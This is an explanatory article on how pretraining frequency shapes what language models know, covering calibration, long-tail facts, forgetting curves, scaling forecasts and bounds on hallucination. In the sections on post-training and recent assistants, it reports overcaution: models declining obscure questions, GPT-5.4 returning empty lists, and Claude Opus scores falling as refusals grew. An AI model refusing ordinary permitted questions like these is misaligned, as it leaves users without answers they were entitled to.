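# How Pretraining Frequency Shapes What Base Models Know, Expect and Appear to Prefer

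## Base models, rare facts and the question of preference

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build one by running a neural network over an enormous body of writing, mostly from the internet, and adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to what people wrote. This stage is called pretraining, and a base model is a language model that has had no further training. Pretraining frequency is the number of times an entity, fact or string of words occurs in the pretraining text. It varies widely. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of documents, while a private citizen's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

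Models tend to be more accurate about what their training text mentions often, and the probabilities they assign also change as events become rarer. A consistent tendency in a model's answers is harder to interpret, because it may only reflect how often people wrote something down, even if it looks like a preference.

### Next-token prediction

Given the text so far, a base model assigns each of the tokens in its vocabulary (words or fragments of words) a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens of a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a next-token predictor also defines a probability distribution over passages. For this reason, Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, classify pretraining as distribution estimation, the statistical task of recovering an unknown distribution from samples.

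Pretraining works by reducing cross-entropy. If p is the distribution the text comes from and q is the model's estimate of it, the cross-entropy is the average of −log q(x) over passages x from p. With base-2 logarithms, this is the average number of bits needed to encode text from p using a code designed for q (*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, 2026). A token that the model gave probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one it gave probability 1/8 takes three.

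Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" the other 30%. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits. Assigning 50% to each raises the loss to 1 bit, and assigning 90% to "tea" and 10% to "coffee" raises it to 1.10. The true split gives the lowest possible loss. This holds in general, because cross-entropy is the entropy of the text distribution p, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and the model's distribution q, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce the text distribution, and sampling from it would give "coffee" 30% of the time.

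No real model matches the training distribution exactly, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that doing so would take a prohibitive amount of data. Because cross-entropy is an average, each passage counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model gives a phrase half the probability it should have, its loss rises by one bit each time the phrase occurs. This adds a hundredth of a bit to the average if the phrase makes up one passage in a hundred, but only a billionth of a bit if it makes up one in a billion. A model can therefore be badly wrong about a rare phrase while its overall loss looks excellent.

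### Zipf's law and the long tail

This matters because rare items make up more than a negligible part of text. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces the observation to Estoup in 1916, before George Kingsley Zipf, the linguist the law is named after.

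If a collection of text mentions 1,000 people and follows the law exactly, with 1,000 mentions of the most famous person, then the second gets 500 mentions, the tenth 100, the hundredth 10 and the thousandth 1. The ten most famous people account for about 39% of the roughly 7,500 total mentions. The 900 least famous appear fewer than ten times each but together account for about 31%. These 900 are the long tail, the many items that are each rare but together make up a large share of the text.

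Real language follows this law only approximately. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* cites a figure that 0.3% of distinct English words make up half of all running text, but cautions that the most common words occur less often than the law predicts. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 books, and one version passed their statistical test for just over 40% of the books. The exact formula matters less here than how unevenly words are used.

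Facts and entities on the web have a similar distribution, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026). The survey treats rarity as a necessary but not sufficient condition for long-tail knowledge. The effect of rarity also depends on language, culture, specialist field and date. For instance, the name of a person from a region with little presence online may be rare and may also be split into many short tokens, which makes it harder to learn than an English name that appears equally often. Any finite sample also leaves out some of the tail, and the total probability of everything left out, called the missing mass, is related to how often models make false statements.

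### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. About 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. Kalai and colleagues borrow an example from weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

Base models become calibrated as a by-product of training on cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from its favored answers on those questions would lower its loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume, plausibly but without a full proof, that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy for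 the network to learn. Their result covers the meaning of an answer as well as its wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" can count as one answer with one combined probability.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Calibration also describes a whole set of questions, not each part of it. For example, a model might be 70% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure people. If it gets 80 of the first group right and 60 of the second, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but underconfident about the famous people and overconfident about the obscure ones. The argument from easy improvements gives the most assurance of calibration on large, common kinds of text and the least on rare ones.

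### World, text and model

Discussions of what a model "thinks is likely" often confuse three distributions: how often things happen in the world, how often people write that they happen, and the model's estimate of what people write. Suppose that writers who mention tossing a fair coin report heads 60% of the time, and that a base model continues such sentences with "heads" 65% of the time. The model's rate is 15 points above the coin's actual rate of 50%. Ten of those points come from the difference between the world and the text, and better training on the same text would not remove them. Only the other five are an error in the model's estimate of the text.

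Wagner and Abend give examples of errors that arise because text differs from the world it describes. Language models associate bananas too strongly with green, presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's color when it is yellow, which is a case of reporting bias. Opinions cause the same problem. If one writer in ten asserts that the Earth is flat, a base model that estimated the text perfectly would assert it in one answer out of ten. Its answers would match what people write exactly, but they would be absurd as an estimate of the Earth's shape.

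Comparing a model with the world therefore cannot, by itself, show that the model has learned badly. Researchers also need an independent measure of the text, which is hard to get for most real training data because the documents are only a sample from an unknown distribution, and often researchers cannot see the documents at all.

### Base models and post-trained models

Most people use language models only as assistants, which developers make by post-training base models. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the cross-entropy loss from pretraining but applies it to example responses to instructions. The model still estimates a distribution of text, but a different and much narrower one. Developers then use preference optimization, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which shifts probability toward responses that raters preferred to an alternative,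 or reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable.

These later methods change what the output probabilities mean. A reward goes to a single response rather than a distribution, so a model earns the most by giving the best response every time. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. For the phrase that continues with "tea" 70% of the time, a good base model outputs "coffee" in three cases out of ten. An assistant rewarded for guessing the next word correctly should always output "tea", and its 100% would not mean that it had lost what it had learned about "coffee". Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to read such probabilities as degrees of confidence. The wording of the prompt can produce some of the same effect in a base model, since in ordinary text a question usually precedes somebody's best answer rather than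 a random draw from the possible ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues are more critical and count the result as a loss of calibration, but they divide the training methods in nearly the same way. Their argument covers pretraining and SFT, both of which use cross-entropy, and gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning. Their evidence is consistent with this, since base models giving short answers are mostly well calibrated and many post-trained models are overconfident.

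There are reasons to expect a frequency effect in a base model to survive post-training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature more than later training does, because it lasts much longer. That conjecture is less safe now than it was in 2023, because post-training has expanded greatly. Other pressures could also hide the effect or make it worse. Badhe and colleagues describe how post-training can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, so that it withholds rare facts the base model could have produced. Kalai and colleagues describe the opposite incentive. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimize for them reward guessing. A result about a base model is therefore at best a hypothesis about the assistant built on it, and vice versa.

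### Three readings of a gap

If a model's probabilities do differ from those of the text, the least interesting explanation is random approximation error. A finite network fitted to a finite sample will overestimate some probabilities and underestimate others, in no predictable pattern. A second model with a different random starting point would make different errors, and over many items the errors would roughly cancel. Random errors can still be harmful, however. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* proves that even a model very close to the text distribution can, in the worst case, drift far from it in overall uncertainty as the passages it generates grow longer.

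On another reading, the error has a structure that comes from frequency and the way networks learn. Badhe and colleagues explain the basic mechanism. The expected size of the correction that a fact makes to the network's parameters is proportional to the fact's frequency, so a rare fact makes few and erratic corrections, which later updates from more common material can overwrite. As a result, networks learn rare tokens substantially later than frequent ones, as *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports. Weight decay, a routine technique that pulls parameters toward zero during training, also affects rare tokens most, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this bias does not show up in the total loss.

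McCoy and colleagues explain why such errors should favor common answers. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output), or how well the output accounts for the input times how common the output is in general. When only one output fits the input, how common each output is should not matter. But suppose the model estimates the fit as 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.05 for a wrong one, when the true values are 1 and 0. If the wrong answer is a hundred times as common in text, its product is more than five times as large, so the wrong answer is chosen. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network faces a problem of this form, not that it literally carries out the multiplication. They also claim that rare answers are harder for language models but still possible.

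The remaining possibility is that the lean comes from a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many kinds of people and characters that appear in text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one predicts an assistant's choices by asking what that character wants and believes. Such a lean should persist when the wording changes and fit the character's other choices, including choices between things that are equally common in text. This explanation applies most naturally to post-trained models, because a base model has no single character and will continue a villain's speech as readily as a nurse's.

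Marks and colleagues also allow that a mistake may come from plain ignorance. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the writer may have wanted a character who gets things wrong, or may not have known any better. The mistake is a fact about the character only in the first case. The three readings are also compatible, because the model learned its personas from text too, and it presumably learned best the types of character that writers use most often.

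How to correct a model's consistent lean, and how much to worry about it, depend on its cause. Suppose an assistant names the same large organization nine times out of ten when users ask it to suggest a charity. It could be copying a habit from text, if writers who recommend charities name that organization about as often. There may then be no gap between model and text, and a different mix of training documents would change the answer. Or the text may mention many charities, but the model has learned too little about the small ones and defaults to the famous name. A user could then fix the problem by pasting in a paragraph about each. If the cause is instead a value, the assistant would keep choosing large, established organizations after reading those paragraphs, even with the names removed, and might show the same preference when it compares suppliers or screens job applicants. This last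 case is the most worrying for anyone who hands such decisions to the assistant. The nine answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so "apparent preference" is the safer term for a consistent lean whose cause is still unknown.

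## Trivia accuracy and the number of supporting documents

A frequency effect on knowledge is easiest to see with trivia. Researchers can take questions with short, settled answers, count how much of the training text supports each answer, and check whether a model does better where the count is higher. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) did this for base models whose training text is public, using questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models answered from memory, with four solved examples in the prompt to show the format, and an answer was marked correct only if it exactly matched one on the accepted list.

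### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, because people phrase a fact in too many ways to search for it directly. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these documents, they used an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" are recognized as the same poet. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. If a question named several entities, they used the one that occurred most often alongside the answer.

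These counts are rough. The team read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. A count of 1,000 may therefore mean only about 330 documents that state the fact. Errors like these would normally weaken a link between count and accuracy rather than create one. Counting documents that mention both entities also matters, because frequent mentions of Dante and of Florence don't help much unless the text connects them. Overall, accuracy rises with the count of either entity alone, but not among questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents.

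Accuracy was strongly linked to the number of supporting documents. BLOOM-176B, a multilingual base model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The same pattern held for the GPT-Neo family of base models and on the Natural Questions dataset. BLOOM-176B was also more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters, on questions with over 100,000 supporting documents. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 supporting documents, so a model's average score on the benchmark is a poor measure of its accuracy on questions with very few.

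Collecting more text of the same kind may not help much with rare facts. Rankings of TriviaQA questions by document count in five corpora correlated at 0.87 or higher, so a fact that is rare in one large collection of text tends to be rare in the others.

### Whether rare questions are simply harder

In Natural Questions, questions about obscure things are no harder than others for people to understand or to answer from a text, so bad wording or ambiguity probably doesn't explain why models fail on them. Five people annotated some of the questions, and Kandpal and colleagues graded each annotator against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result doesn't measure what people remember. Questions about obscure things may even be easier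 to answer from a text, since Wikipedia's pages on obscure subjects are shorter.

To test whether the relationship is causal, the researchers first trained a baseline model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered crawl of the web. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every supporting document for those questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on the questions that had originally had many documents. Some of this drop reflects a general decline, because the new model also took 30% fewer training steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, so their comparison doesn't separate out that decline. But a slight decline is unlikely to account for the whole effect, and it wouldn't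 explain why accuracy fell most on the questions that lost the most documents.

The two models scored about the same on questions with few supporting documents because both scored badly. Suppose the baseline gets 4 of 100 rare questions right and the retrained model gets 2. That difference could easily be chance, and even a complete loss of knowledge could lower the score by only 4 points. The eight documents behind a rare fact might have made the right answer a hundred times more probable without making it the model's first choice, and accuracy would not reflect that. The experiment also deletes all of a fact's documents at once, so it can't show what a model gains when a fact goes from 10 documents to 100. To measure that, researchers have to add facts to the training text and track their probabilities.

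### How a fact gains and loses probability

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied fact learning in OLMo, a base model whose developers released partly trained versions along with the training data. The team had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed OLMo's pretraining and inserted the descriptions into the text, some once and others ten times at intervals of 100 steps. A step is one update of the model's parameters, here on a batch of 2,048 text sequences. After each step, they measured the log probability the model gave to the final words of test sentences about the invented facts.

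When a model sees a fact in training, the fact's log probability rises within a few dozen steps. Training on other text then erodes the gain, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each new exposure adds to whatever remains of the earlier gains. If enough accumulates, the right answer should overtake wrong answers, including some that are more common in text, and the model will start to give it. This last step is an inference, because Chang and colleagues measured probabilities, not the model's answers.

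They describe the forgetting with a simple formula. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁).

For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo in the middle of pretraining, the decay constant a was between 0.21 and 0.25 for both the exact sentences and their paraphrases. With base-10 logarithms, a constant of 0.25 means the model loses a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

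Suppose that a model initially gives the correct birthplace of an obscure poet a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each mention raises the natural logarithm of that probability by 0.5, which multiplies the probability by about 1.65. With a decay constant of 0.25, three quarters of the gain in log probability is left after 10 steps, half after 100, a quarter after 1,000 and none after 10,000. If mentions come 20,000 steps apart, the probability is back at 1 in 1,000 well before each new mention. Training for 1 million steps instead of 100,000 would therefore increase the number of mentions from five to 50 without raising the final probability.

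Models answer questions about more frequent facts more accurately than frequency alone would suggest. The table is based on the assumption that the gain from each mention fades independently of the others and that these gains add up.

| Steps between mentions | Mentions in 100,000 steps | Gain in log probability left before the next mention | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 19% |
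| 1,000 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.15% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.1% |

Mentioning the fact every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 cuts the lasting gain about twelvefold and the final probability more than a hundredfold. The starting probability and the size of each gain are invented, but the overall pattern follows from the forgetting curve.

Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still accumulate knowledge of a fact. They offer it as a hypothesis, since it comes from extrapolating the forgetting curve beyond the steps they measured, and they expect it to differ between kinds of facts. It also depends on training settings. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made forgetting faster. The lower learning rate used late in training made it slower, so a rare fact that appears near the end of a run has a better chance of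 being retained. A larger model gained more from each exposure, but a model that had already been trained on more text did not. Exact copies of a passage gave a bigger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the experiment.

### Exposure thresholds

It is easiest to measure how many exposures a fact needs by using invented facts, because the experimenter controls every mention. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained base models from scratch on biographies of fictional people, with birth dates, universities and employers drawn mostly at random. A model can't guess random facts, so the researchers could measure its knowledge in bits. For example, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to store. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times,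 in any wording, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

By those numbers, models store rare facts fairly well, since a tenth of the exposures still gives half the storage. But the training text contained only useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven of every eight tokens junk, the amount of useful knowledge the model could store fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact, 3 with 300 exposures, and 1.3 with 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, so much of the damage came from the model being unable to distinguish useful text from junk.

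In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that competition of this kind can produce a sharp cutoff. They mixed 320,000 synthetic biographies into ordinary web text and trained a small base model with 70 million parameters on the mixture. When biographies made up 25% or less of the text, the model learned almost none of them. Above about 30%, its accuracy began to climb. With the share fixed at 20%, accuracy was still close to zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, also learned almost none of them after seeing each about 200 times.

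Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it lowers the average loss the most. Rare passages barely affect that average, so storing a fact below a certain frequency lowers the loss less than using the same capacity to model everything else slightly better. They derive from this that the lowest frequency at which a model of size M learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28 for their data, and they measured 1.15. With the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

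This account implies that removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn the rest. In one test, a model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When 44% of the biographies were removed and the rest were repeated more often in the same amount of text, accuracy rose to about 40%. When slightly fewer were removed, 37.5%, accuracy was still near zero.

Gu and colleagues looked for the same cutoff in real facts using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues built from the database Wikidata. PopQA lists the monthly page views of each question's Wikipedia article, which researchers use as a stand-in for how often the web mentions the fact. For each of several base models, Gu and colleagues found the popularity above which the model answered 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold fell with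 model size roughly as a power law, although the slope differed between families.

The synthetic thresholds don't carry over directly to real text. BLOOM-176B correctly answered a quarter of the TriviaQA questions that had only about ten supporting documents each, while the small model had learned nothing from thousands of exposures. BLOOM is some 2,500 times larger, and real facts aren't random. A person's name often hints at a country, and a trivia question may leave only a few plausible answers. The document counts also leave out BLOOM's non-English training text.

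### The forecast of a quadrillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions about rare facts. They plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 supporting documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98). They then extended the line to human accuracy. In their introduction they mention one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), but in their detailed analysis they put the figure for BLOOM above one quintillion (10¹⁸).

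Both numbers are far beyond the data. The BLOOM models span about two and a half orders of magnitude in size. A quadrillion parameters is nearly four orders of magnitude above the largest of them, and a quintillion is nearly seven. In 2022 it was reasonable to argue from the line that scaling alone would not solve the problem soon, but there was little reason to trust its exact endpoint.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) comes closest to testing the forecast on recent models. Li, who is not Allen-Zhu's co-author, put about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity to 201 models, most of them assistants rather than base models. The easiest tier holds facts that even a model with half a billion parameters gets right. The hardest includes the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer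 them, so the tiers measure how difficult questions are for models, which is only an indirect measure of frequency.

Part of the older result has held up. Across 93 open models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score over the seven tiers by about 16 points. Between late 2023 and mid-2026, models of the same size did not get detectably better at these questions, although they improved greatly at reasoning.

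The average follows a straight line, but the individual tiers follow curves. Accuracy in a tier stays low for small models, climbs steeply over some range of sizes and then levels off, as one would expect if each model has a cutoff frequency. Ten times the parameters adds 30 points in the fourth tier but only 8 in the sixth, where most open models are still on the low, flat part of the curve. Extending a straight line from there greatly overestimates the size needed for high accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of the sixth-tier questions without reasoning first. At 8 points per factor of ten, reaching 67% would take several quintillion parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% in this tier, also without reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, but a quintillion parameters at one byte each would fill a million one-terabyte drives.

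The comparison has flaws. A question enters the sixth tier only if Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, got it wrong, which pushes down the scores of similar open models. GPT-5.5's training data may also have included more about these subjects, making them less rare for it. And repeating the original test would require counting documents in training text that OpenAI does not publish. Even so, the result makes the quintillion figure hard to defend as an estimate of the model size needed to answer questions of a given rarity. Kandpal and colleagues were right that there was a tail that scaling had not reached. In Li's seventh tier, the best models score only 22% to 28%, and Li attributes some of that to lucky guesses.

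### What recent assistants say about popular and obscure subjects

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked assistants to list everything they knew about a subject, rather than answer set questions about particular facts. They scored each list on precision, the share of its statements that a reference collection supported, and on recall, the share of the collection's facts that the list contained. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, and tested 200 subjects in each of three groups: fewer than 20 statements, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. The table gives the results for the least and the most popular groups.

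| Model | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular | Recall, least popular | Recall, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 62% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 48% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 43% | 9% | 9% |

As expected, DeepSeek V3.2 does better on popular subjects by both measures. GPT-5.4 recovers much more of the reference material about popular subjects, but its precision is higher on obscure ones. Judging by precision alone would make it seem to know obscure subjects better.

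A likely reason is that GPT-5.4 wrote longer lists about popular subjects and included less certain facts. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In a separate experiment, when Giordano and Razniewski asked for moderately long lists instead of the shortest ones, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 21% to 28% and its precision fell from 66% to 54%. The reference collection may also have lowered measured precision for popular subjects. It consisted of a Wikipedia article and at most 20 web documents per subject, so a true but minor detail about a celebrity could easily fail the check. With 500 statements checked in each group, the 7-point fall in precision is only a little more than twice its standard error.

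Assistants may also decline to answer, which base models seldom do. In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and the researchers suspect that safety training taught it to abstain. Li found a similar effect in Claude Opus, whose score fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8 as refusals became more common. Li scores both refusals and wrong answers as zero, so the drop probably reflects caution more than lost knowledge. A low score on rare facts is therefore harder to interpret for an assistant than for BLOOM.

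### Missing facts and facts out of reach

If a model fails on rare questions because it lacks the fact, supplying the fact should close the gap. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions, and the models did better on rare questions than on common ones, just as the human annotators had. An ordinary search program that fetched three paragraphs also helped most with rare questions, although it was slightly worse at finding the right text for them. The base models could evidently understand the questions and use the answers, but did not have the facts stored in their parameters.

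A passage would help just as much, though, if the model had stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the question alone. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the text leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question placed right after the text. If the model usually succeeded at either task, they counted the fact as stored. To count the fact as recalled, they required the model to answer four questions about it without the surrounding text, including two reversed so that the original subject became the answer.

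For Gemini-3-Pro, an assistant, storage hardly depended on popularity. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning first cut the gap from 21 points to 12.5. The storage test is more lenient than the recall test, and its scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap. Still, Gemini-3-Pro's parameters contained many of the rare facts it failed to give.

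Small models still fail to store many of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the version with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the strongest models has shifted from storing facts to recalling them.

That conclusion may hold only for the upper part of the tail. Even a seldom-read Wikipedia page comes from a source that developers are likely to favor when choosing training text. Li's results suggest that the conclusion fails further down the tail. In the sixth tier, letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score from 16.5% to 46.4%, so it had access to far more than its direct answers showed. In the seventh tier, reasoning no longer helped on average across models, and the more likely explanation is that the models never stored most of the facts.

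## Facts seen once and the rate of false statements

A base model that has not stored a fact still assigns probabilities to the possible answers, so sampling from it can produce a plausible but false statement, called a hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that for certain kinds of facts, a calibrated model must hallucinate at some minimum rate. Anyone with the training text can estimate this minimum rate by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the text.

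### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing devised the counting method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone draws 1,000 statements at random from a large body of text. Of these, 200 appear only once in the sample, and the other 800 draws are of 150 statements that each appear more than once. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement drawn will be one the sample doesn't contain. The Good–Turing method estimates it as the 200 statements seen once divided by the 1,000 draws (not by the 350 distinct statements), or 20%. When the items are facts, the share of draws seen only once is called the monofact rate.

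If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it appeared only once and is therefore missing from the other 999. A statement drawn after the first 1,000 has nearly the same chance of being new, which is why this method works.

Collecting more text lowers the missing mass, but often slowly, because a larger collection adds new rare facts as well as new mentions of old ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections that roughly follow Zipf's law, the share of distinct items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

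### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala assume conditions that ought to make errors unlikely. Every training document states at most one fact, everything in the training text is true, and the world doesn't change. The model generates statements without a prompt, so misleading questions can't cause errors. Their example of a fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday.

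Two further assumptions do most of the work. There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, since Wilkins could have eaten many other things in many other places. And the facts are regular, meaning that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in text. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

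where n is the number of training documents. Calibration here concerns whole statements. If one groups together the statements to which a model gives similar probabilities, those probabilities should match the average frequency of the group's statements in the text distribution. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make this true. A model that gives rare sentences too little probability is miscalibrated in this sense, which lowers the floor.

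If a training set of a million statements has a monofact rate of 20%, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms come to 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points. At least 19.3% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements are then false. With 5 points of miscalibration, the minimum is 14.3%.

Facts missing from the training set make up about 20% of the text distribution, so a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about 20% of its probability. Nothing in the training text indicates which unseen statements are true. False ones far outnumber true ones, so they receive almost all of that 20%.

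A model that reproduced the text distribution exactly would be calibrated and would never produce a falsehood, since all the text is true. The theorem allows such a model to exist but implies that no training method is likely to find it, because the sample doesn't contain the information needed. A model could also avoid errors by only repeating its training statements. But it would give zero probability to statements that make up 20% of the text, and its miscalibration would be large enough to reduce the theorem's bound to zero.

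Kalai and Vempala also show that a much higher floor on the error rate could not hold for every calibrated model. They describe a program that outputs a random unseen statement with a probability equal to the monofact rate and otherwise repeats a random training statement. The program would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its error rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

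Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The guarantee is weaker with less data. Their formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% with 100 million training examples but less than 8% with a million.

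### Arbitrary and systematic facts

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Sums and comparisons of numbers are systematic, so a model that has learned how to compare numbers can correctly judge that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has ever written that down. Unseen true statements about numbers are therefore more likely, given the training text, than unseen false ones, so the regularity assumption fails.

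Models also make mistakes on systematic questions, but for a different reason. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an assistant, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The researchers attribute the error to a poor model rather than a missing fact, partly because models receive text as multi-letter tokens rather than single letters.

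Many real facts are partly predictable. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a name can hint at a birthplace. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a weaker assumption, that an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely as the average one. This multiplies the third term of the bound by r. In the example above, setting r to 1,000 raises that term from 0.03 to 30 points, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The bound is therefore most convincing for facts with very little pattern or a very large number of false alternatives.

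The monofact rate also doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. A published article usually appears in several places, such as its authors' web pages and academic indexes, so few references should be monofacts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. That fits the training experiments in which small models failed to learn biographies they had seen many times. The monofact rate is a lower limit on the error rate, and the real error rate can be far higher.

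### Changing the monofact rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each row a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few rows very many copies and most rows few. They then sampled 10,000 rows for training. By changing one parameter of the distribution, they could produce training sets of mostly repeated or mostly unique rows.

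As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated rows that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows a 50% error rate at a monofact rate of 100% because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

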